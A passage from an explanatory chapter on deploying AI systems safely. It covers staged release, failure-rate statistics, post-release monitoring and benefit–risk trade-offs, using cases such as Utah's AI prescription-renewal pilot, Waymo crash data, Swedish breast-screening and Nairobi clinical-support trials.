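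The biggest step is from approval beforehand to review afterwards, because an error can then reach a patient or passenger before anyone sees it. Some organisations add a stage in between where the program acts alone but people review every case soon afterwards.

At every stage, somebody must have the power to stop the program. The developer should have it, but a developer that has spent years on a program will be tempted to explain away a bad result. In large drug trials, a committee of outside experts therefore sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. Writing down in advance which results would halt the release also helps. The people who deal with single cases, such as pharmacists and nurses, also need a way to stop one action without shutting down the whole program.

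### The rule of three

If reviewers check n cases and find no serious failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious failures is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**, and it comes from the same calculation as the one for test miles without a new hazard. The limit is about 1.2 per cent after 250 cases and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no serious failure.

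The true rate may be far lower than the limit. But while the early stages usually reveal frequent failures, they can miss rare ones. A program that makes one serious error per 1,000 cases has a 78 per cent chance of handling 250 cases without one, and a 29 per cent chance of handling 1,250. If it then handled 100,000 cases a year, it would make about 100 serious errors a year.

The rule also depends on several conditions:

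- Later cases must resemble the ones tested. Early users may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with computers than those who come later.
- The cases must be reasonably independent. Five renewals for one patient tell us less than one renewal for each of five patients.
- Reviewers must recognise every serious failure. If they would notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.
- The program must stay the same, since a clean run by last month's version is only indirect evidence about this month's.

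If reviewers find one serious failure in n cases, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so 1,000 cases would put the rate below 0.47 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

### What a sample misses

Once a program acts alone, reviewers usually check only some of its work. Suppose it makes ten serious errors in 10,000 cases, and reviewers check a random 10 per cent of the cases. On average, they will see one of the errors, but there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) that they see none. If they check only 5 per cent, that chance rises to 60 per cent.

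Random samples are much better at measuring common faults than rare ones. If the program gave the wrong dose 5 per cent of the time, a sample of 1,000 cases would contain about 50 of these errors.

Reviewers can find more of the rare errors by concentrating on risky cases. Suppose eight of the ten errors affect the 500 patients who take blood thinners. Reviewing all 500, plus a random 500 of the others, takes no more work than a 10 per cent sample and would find about eight errors instead of one. The random sample is still necessary because the reviewers don't fully know which cases are risky.

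### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah officials waived these requirements for a trial. The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

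The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine. The system checks Surescripts, a database of prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, and applies clinical guidelines. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts can refer a renewal to one of the company's doctors.

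The system may renew only about 190 listed medicines, including birth control pills and common drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The list excludes controlled substances, injected drugs, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the state, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state also removed several other risky medicines before the launch, on the advice of clinical experts.

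The agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of results |

Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement counts patients, not renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10 per cent sample in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase. However, the head of the state's AI office can approve written changes to the plan, so the company may be following a stricter count in practice.

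The choice of what to count makes a large difference. If 250 patients had one renewal each, spread over 190 medicines, the average would be 1.3 renewals per medicine, and many medicines would have few or none. The rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate for the mixture as a whole, but there would be almost no evidence about a rarely used heart drug. The list has at least nine classes of medicine, so 250 renewals in each would require at least 2,250 reviews.

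The agreement lists the measures the company must report, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set the levels required. Utah did set levels in a similar trial by a company called Legion, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Legion's system also renews prescriptions, and stops if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania. Doctors must agree with it in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

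Evidence from before the launch was limited. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a medicine for another three months. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a March article, criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation.

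### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to doctors, who judged 31 per cent of these referrals overly cautious. For every 100 cases, the results are roughly as follows.

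| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor thought this was right | 19 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor thought this was too cautious | 9 |

The 97 per cent figure is biased upwards, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore only raise the level of agreement. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first ones accepted, they would probably have questioned some of those too.

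Some disagreement is normal, because doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between doctors is a fairer standard for the AI than perfect agreement. Even so, neither 91 nor 97 per cent would meet the standard Utah set for Legion, although the two trials may define agreement differently.

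A more serious weakness is that the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a new kidney disease, the AI and both doctors could agree on a dangerous renewal. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that doctors who didn't agree wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

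The state welcomed the excess caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This might help many of the nine patients in 100 who were referred unnecessarily, but it might also lead the AI to approve some unsafe renewals that it now refers. The first months' results would not show how many.

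### Fewer than 600 renewals

KUER, a public radio station in Utah, published later figures on 22 October 2026, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from Doctronic's reports to the state. The company received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or under 26 per cent, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

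This figure and the 72 per cent probably have different denominators. The first results seem to cover cases in which the AI reached a clinical decision, while the later figure covers all requests. Under the agreement, a request can fail well before that decision, for example if the system can't confirm who the patient is or read the label, and some patients may simply give up. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72 per cent of the cases it assessed, 600 renewals would mean about 830 assessed cases and nearly 1,500 requests that ended earlier. But the AI may also have become more cautious, or doctors may have held up some of the renewals it recommended. Nonalgorithmic gives no breakdown that would show which of these happened.

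In either case, the pilot had helped far fewer people than you would guess from the number of requests. A patient who spends ten minutes on an application that fails and then has to call a clinic anyway is slightly worse off than before.

Doctronic has reported no adverse events, but in 13 of the reviewed renewals both doctors disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If doctors had reviewed 600 renewals by then, that would be 2.2 per cent, and the true rate could be as high as about 3.4 per cent. The doctors had a chance to stop these renewals because they reviewed each one before it was issued. At the same rate, a system that acted alone would issue more than 200 such renewals in every 10,000, and reviewers in phase three would see only 10 to 20 of them.

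### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after the system was in use. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor can adjust a dose, notice a side effect or find that a medicine no longer works. Without that check, patients might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

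The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They said phase two would begin only after the system had proved consistently safe. They invited the board to examine the results with them but pointed out that the board's role was advisory. The state's AI office and the company can each end the agreement at any time, for any reason, but the board can't.

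The reply answers the objection only for phase one, when doctors approve every renewal, which gives patients an imperfect safeguard. The board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when most patients would get a renewal without a doctor first reviewing their case. The board also assumes that ordinary refills involve the careful reassessment it describes, which the state soon challenged.

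The dispute was also about who was competent to judge the evidence. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the program in July. The AI office has since set up a working group with the medical board.

### Missing health records

Doctronic's system can see which medicines a pharmacy has dispensed, but a patient's full health record may also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy, a bad reaction to a single dose or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to full health records.

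The memorandum argues that ordinary practice often falls short of the ideal too. Doctors who cover for a colleague may approve a queue of refills with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew medicines for patients whose records they don't have. Utah's pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. But the memorandum concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors have other sources of information, such as a face-to-face conversation or a physical examination, and that missing records matter most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's system does.

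The office considered whether to require either access to the records or a free video appointment with a doctor, to recommend them and record why patients declined, or to leave the pilot as it was. It chose to recommend them. A requirement would have excluded some of the people the pilot was meant to help, since about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

The office also argued, less convincingly, that the list already excluded the drugs for which records mattered most, so requiring access to records would add little safety. Yet the same memorandum proposed laboratory tests for several drugs still on the list.

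| Medicine | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor. Start with 30 days' supply, require a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file |
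| Prednisone and other corticosteroids | Never renew short courses automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at 60 days and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

These changes are sensible, and starting slowly let the state tighten the rules while doctors were still checking every renewal. The changes show that the original list was riskier than its description suggested. Jaiswal and colleagues described the underlying problem in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, in a line that Nonalgorithmic quotes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Nonalgorithmic adds that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, and a drug for heart failure also need blood tests.

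The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and limited most damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It wanted the malpractice clause removed and the limit lifted for renewals under the pilot. The State of Utah's later slides list updated terms, better requirements for health records, clearer procedures for certain drugs and the removal of one drug.

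### The position in late 2026

The company told reporters in July that it expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon, but in August the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. Phase one would have been expected to end sooner if it required only 250 patients in total, but the delay would make sense if the state wanted 250 renewals in each class of drug. With fewer than 600 renewals across nine classes, the average would have been below 70 per class.

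Nonalgorithmic reported in November that ten outside clinicians, volunteers rather than official auditors, were reviewing Doctronic's figures. This is still better than relying on the company's own doctors, and it deals with part of the criticism from March. To judge the system properly, the volunteers would need patients' full health records as well as the AI's transcripts.

The evidence of benefit was weaker than the evidence of safety. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, because the office had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. This puts safety first, but it also means the state may have to decide on wider use before it knows how many people take their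 medicines more reliably.

Utah has widened the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. In one, an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne, and doctors review every case for now, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). A first prescription is harder to judge than a renewal because nobody has yet seen how the patient responds to the drug. Utah's draft law would still require a temporary state agreement for any system that acts before a clinician's review.

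Utah now expects companies to publish more about how their pilots progress. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, quarterly public reports should give the date of each phase change, the results that justified it, and how often reviewers disagree with the AI compared with how often they disagree with one another. A company that must publish its reasons for starting a new phase will find it harder to start one merely because time has passed.

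### Monitoring after release

A program that performed well enough to run independently can become less accurate later. **Drift** is a distribution shift that develops while a program is in service, as when COVID-19 patients changed what a fever was likely to indicate at the University of Michigan. Outcomes are the best evidence of drift, but they can take months to arrive, so organisations also monitor the program's inputs and outputs.

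Suppose a renewal program assesses 200 cases a week and normally refers 28 per cent of them, or 56. If only chance were at work, the number would usually fall between about 43 and 69. If the program refers only 30 one week, something has probably changed. The patients may be healthier, or a software fault may have stopped the program from asking about side effects. Staff can't tell which from the number alone, but they have a reason to investigate before anyone reports an injury.

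The agreement with Doctronic also provides for a language model to review every conversation. This covers the conversations that a 10 per cent sample leaves out, and the model may detect that the system skipped a question. But it works from the same conversation as the system did, so it can't detect a diagnosis that the patient never mentioned.

Incident reports can reveal problems that no measurement was designed to find, but only if somebody connects the harm with the program. Doctronic must report complaints and any adverse outcome it learns of. If a patient on apixaban bleeds and goes to hospital, the hospital may never find out that an AI renewed the drug, and the company may never hear about the bleeding. So a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety unless someone looks for harm, for instance by calling a random sample of patients a month after their renewals or by checking hospital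 records.

### Controlling updates

Updates are necessary, but they can introduce new faults, as Waymo's did with stopped school buses. Strictly speaking, every update restarts the count in the rule of three. If reviewers check 300 cases a month and the developer changes the program every month, no version is checked on enough cases to bring the upper limit on its failure rate below 1 per cent.

Most updates leave most decisions unchanged, so developers don't have to evaluate each new version from scratch. They can run it alongside the old one, without using its output, and examine the cases on which the two differ. If two versions of a medical program differ on 40 of 10,000 cases, doctors can review all 40. This comparison reveals new faults only if the 10,000 cases include the circumstances that trigger them. It also can't reveal errors that both versions make, though the update didn't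 cause those. Developers can then release the new version to a small share of users first and keep the old one ready in case of trouble.

In the United States, makers of medical devices normally need the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is impractical for software that they regularly retrain. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a **predetermined change control plan** along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

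For example, a company whose program reads retinal photographs might plan to support a second model of camera. The plan could require the company to photograph 500 patients with both cameras and to release the update only if the program detects disease almost as well with the new one. If the program fails the test, the company can't use the plan to release the update. Such a plan works for changes that the company can foresee, but an unexpected fault may need a correction that no plan describes.

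ABC News reports that Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. They regard their AI as part of medical practice, which the states regulate. Their agreement with Utah provides for regular updates and for training the AI on clinical outcomes, but its description of the phases doesn't say when an updated system must return to an earlier phase. Rewording one question might not require a return to phase one, but a change that made the AI approve more renewals should.

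### Withdrawing a program

Michigan could turn off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because doctors and nurses were still diagnosing sepsis in the usual way. Turning a program off is harder if it has replaced the old procedure and the staff who knew that procedure have left. An organisation that wants to be able to turn a program off therefore has to keep an alternative working, which uses up some of the program's savings.

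Stopping a program does not undo what it has already done. If Utah ended the pilot because of a fault in how the AI handled blood thinners, some patients would still have up to 90 days' supply at home. Doctronic would have to find and contact them, which should be possible because the agreement requires it to log every decision the system makes. Patients would also need another way to renew their medicines, which would be hardest for those without a regular doctor.

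## Deciding whether the benefits justify deployment

Scope limits, supervision and slow release can make a program safer, but somebody still has to decide whether to use it at all. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) described the choice as a trade-off between the benefits of computers, such as speed and precision, and the danger when a critical system fails to do what people intended. That danger may be so great for some tasks that no benefit could justify it, but for others, refusing an imperfect program may lead to more deaths than using it.

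### Thompson's argument

In the 1980s, military planners were considering launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear missiles as soon as sensors detect an enemy launch. New missiles in Europe could reach their targets within eight minutes. People might not be able to judge a warning reliably in that time, so some planners wanted expert systems to do it. The Edinburgh computer scientist Henry Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article written with the group Computing and Social Responsibility, replied that no computer could do it reliably either. The argument runs as follows:

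1. A program can be relied on only in circumstances that its specification describes.
2. In a complex task, where the meaning of a signal depends on its context, nobody can list all the circumstances in advance.
3. Designers usually discover the missing circumstances when the program fails in service, but in some tasks the first failure leaves no chance to correct anything.
4. Simulation cannot replace that experience, because people build the simulator from the same incomplete specification.
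5. Such programs must therefore not run without human supervision, and nobody should deploy them where effective supervision is impossible.

Thompson used a billing program to illustrate how people ordinarily find gaps. The program subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the units used, and bills for the rest. A customer who has used nothing since the last payment therefore gets a bill for £0.00. The company apologises and adds an exception, which makes the program slightly better. This way of finding gaps could fail for a program that launches missiles, because a mistaken launch might leave nobody to make the correction.

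Like Smith's argument, this one applies even to software that meets its specification exactly. Thompson concluded that automatic launch systems and automatic safety controls for nuclear reactors could never be made reliable.

### How well the premises hold

Thompson set out to refute the idea that a computer would be infallible, and the argument succeeds. But it does not show that a computer would do worse than a person with the same eight minutes, since people also meet cases that nobody foresaw. According to Thompson, officers took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the moonrise alarm was false. A person supervising launch on warning would not have had that long, so the danger came from the policy as much as from the computer.

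The claim that programs depend on a list of circumstances fairly described expert systems, but it does not fit learned systems. A program that reads mammograms can judge an image unlike any its developers described. Its developers still can't tell in advance which new circumstances it will handle well, and the pneumonia model learned a dangerous pattern from accurate data. The argument therefore needs the weaker premise that nobody can verify beforehand that a program will cope with everything it meets. The rest of the argument works just as well with this premise.

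Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by simplifying the task. Driverless metro trains have run in Lille, France, since 1983, although Thompson mentioned automatic trains as another worrying proposal. Doors along the platform edge keep passengers off the track, so the trains face far fewer kinds of situations than a car does.

Thompson was also too sweeping about reactors. Power stations have long had systems that shut a reactor down automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. This works because a needless shutdown usually loses only some electricity, so designers can set the limits cautiously. Shutting down doesn't always prevent damage: the reactor at Three Mile Island shut itself down within seconds, but its core was damaged later because it was still producing heat and had lost its cooling water. A launch system is much harder to make safe this way, because its automatic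 action is the dangerous one.

The premise about first failures needs a distinction between harm that nobody can undo and harm that nobody can learn from. Nobody could undo the death in Tempe, but Uber's engineers could examine what had happened and change the software. A nuclear war might leave no such opportunity. Engineers can learn from the failures of most dangerous programs in use today, including those in cars and hospitals. Being able to learn from a death doesn't make it acceptable, but it means the failure rate can fall over time.

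Developers can also find some failures before deployment without a simulator. In England, researchers first tested Google's mammography program on 115,973 old mammograms, then ran a silent trial on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the silent trial revealed a distribution shift, and researchers had to adjust the program's threshold. A simulator built from the old records would probably have missed this, because the shift was a difference between those records and the new cases.

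A warning system can have a silent trial too, watching the real sky for years with no connection to any missile. Its operators will learn about moonrises, satellites and other sources of false alarms. But a silent trial can test a program only on events that happen during the trial, and the operators can't wait for a nuclear attack. They therefore won't learn how the system behaves during one, or in a crisis when an enemy is jamming the radar and moving its forces.

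Thompson's conclusion therefore holds for fewer tasks than Thompson intended. People should not hand a decision to a program if the program could face a wide range of circumstances, a single failure could be catastrophic, nobody can test the program on a real instance of the decisive case, and no supervisor would have time to correct a mistake. Launch on warning meets all four conditions. Any supervision has to be effective, which is hard to achieve given what experiments have found about automation bias. A country also gives up fairly little by refusing launch on warning if some of its missiles, such as those on submarines, would survive an attack.

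Some engineers still hold this view of nuclear weapons. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues for keeping technologies that nobody can assure, including AI, out of nuclear command systems. She would also minimise ordinary software wherever simpler hardware can do the job.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

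For most tasks, refusing a program leaves in place a practice that is also harmful. For example, more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used to estimate the effect of releasing automated cars before they were close to perfect. The model compared road deaths with and without the cars under 500 sets of assumptions. Early release saved more lives than waiting in the short term under most of these sets, and in the long term under all of them.

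RAND sets out two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better than today's drivers by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

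The difference of about 520,000 lives depends on assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve. RAND explains that users supply those figures and the model calculates the results.

By a rough calculation, automated cars that did 1 per cent of all driving and were 10 per cent safer would prevent about 37 of 37,000 road deaths a year. If they did 80 per cent of the driving and were 90 per cent safer, they would prevent about 26,600. So almost all the lives saved by early release come from the excellent cars of later decades. Early release saves so many lives in the model because of the assumption that it brings those cars into wide use sooner. If engineers could make the same progress with a small, closely supervised fleet, regulators could wait for better cars and give up much less of the benefit.

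Events since 2017 support part of the assumption. Waymo's cars have improved by driving on public roads, but the company has done this with a few thousand taxis, and without selling cars to the public when they were barely better than human drivers. Kalra also thought that the right policy probably lay somewhere between the two scenarios, because a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and cost more lives than either. (Kalra's husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the research.)

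### What the crash figures show

Kalra and Groves noted in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell whether a self-driving car was safer than a human driver. There is now much better evidence, at least for Waymo. Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. It calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 55 more crashes causing serious injury or death, and 357 more in which an airbag inflated. These are reductions of 95 and 82 per cent, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

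The company chose the method behind those figures, so an outside comparison is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, published one in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The result varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated cars than for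 human drivers.

There is still little evidence on deaths. US traffic crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so even average human driving would produce only about three deaths in 271 million miles. A difference of one or two could easily be chance. The RAND model counts deaths, so Waymo's record on crashes and injuries supports the model's safety assumptions only indirectly.

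The average human driver may also be the wrong comparison for a particular trip, because that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A passenger who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober professional driver probably gains less from a Waymo than the overall figures suggest, while someone who would have driven home after drinking gains more.

For a known fault, such as the one with school buses, the relevant comparison is between Waymo's service with and without a restriction, not between Waymo and human drivers.

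### Breast screening in Sweden

A randomised trial can compare a program with current practice more directly, because it assigns people to one or the other at random. MASAI, the largest completed trial of AI in breast screening, assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

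In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for them.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher than the rate without it. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI met this criterion. The trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because a difference of that size could be due to chance.

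Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers diagnosed at screening or before the next screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for ordinary screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, a large benefit in itself because breast radiologists are scarce.

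It is harder to say how much the women gained. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Those figures and the detection rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, the next screening would probably have found the cancer in many of the other 65 women, when it might have been harder to treat. Some may have been treated unnecessarily, for growths that would never have made them ill. It would take many more years to learn whether AI prevented deaths.

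In the small British experiment on automation bias, when experienced readers used a program, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did without it. The Swedish trial measured the overall effect of a different program in a real clinic, where the cancers that radiologists found with its help outnumbered any they missed because of it. These results are compatible, and a health service needs to know both. In November 2026, England began its own trial, which is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

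### AI advice in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship. In 2025 it tested AI Consult, a program that sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician has read it, but the clinician still makes the decision.

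*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic to see the AI's advice. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. In the main study period, clinicians with AI made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (in roughly 29 per cent of visits, compared with 35 per cent without AI) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (roughly 49 per cent, compared with 57 per cent).

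Measuring present practice matters because a program that would seem reckless compared with a perfect doctor may be a great help in a clinic where reviewers find errors in more than half of the treatment plans. In this study, however, the reviewers agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. They also saw only the written records, and clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped write it.

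The advice also did little good until Penda worked to get clinicians to use it. At first, clinicians who could see the AI's serious (red) alerts left them unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't. Penda made the program faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the group without AI.

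Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) therefore made patients' health the main measure of a second trial. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned the clinics' 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI and 2.0 per cent without. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that there were fewer failures with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

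Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans better. They also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They judged 92 per cent safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of these cases. The program cost four cents per patient and appeared to save 15 cents on antibiotics.

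The trial found no sign that AI had injured anyone, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that it was too small to detect rare harms. It could also have missed rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and says that, without the AI tool, she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One such child would hardly change an average over thousands of patients, most of whom had infections and would soon recover anyway. The researchers estimated that detecting a modest difference in outcomes such as death or hospital admission could require a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

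Together, the two studies make a fair case for using such a program under supervision, because it is cheap and apparently safe, and it improves some decisions. They don't support letting it replace the clinicians, which neither study tested. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so a trial of a newer model might find a larger effect.

Much simpler software had already helped Penda. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based reminders for common conditions to its electronic records and worked on quality in other ways. Within a year, clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent. Before deploying a program that nobody fully understands, an organisation should check how much of the benefit it could get from one that people do understand.

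### A break-even calculation

An organisation can compare a program with present practice if it knows roughly how often the program errs and how much harm present practice causes. Suppose a clinic handles 10,000 cases a year, and patients suffer from a delay in 6 per cent of them. If each delay counts as 1 unit of harm, the yearly total is 600. A program could end the delays, but it would make an error in 1 per cent of cases, and each error would count as 20 units. Using it for every case would cause 100 errors and 2,000 units of harm, so the clinic should refuse it.

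Suppose, however, that 93 of the 100 errors occur in 3,000 difficult cases that staff can recognise beforehand. The program errs in only 0.1 per cent of the other 7,000. The clinic could use it for those and handle the difficult cases as before.

| Policy | Cost of delays | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Program for all 10,000 cases | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
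| Program for the 7,000 easier cases | 180 | 140 | 320 |

The restricted program nearly halves the loss. To find the error rate at which it stops being worthwhile, let e be the rate in the easier cases. The clinic breaks even when

7,000 × e × 20 + 180 = 600

which gives e = 0.3 per cent. The number of cases doesn't affect this result. In each case, the program removes a 6 per cent chance of losing 1 and adds a chance e of losing 20, so it helps whenever e is below 0.06/20.

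The example assumes that staff never make the more serious kind of error. If they made it in 0.2 per cent of the easier cases, the program would remove those errors too, and the break-even rate would rise to 0.5 per cent. Supervision has the opposite effect. The restricted program saves 280 over 7,000 cases, or 0.04 per case, so the saving disappears if every case has to be checked and the checks cost more than 0.04 each and find no errors.

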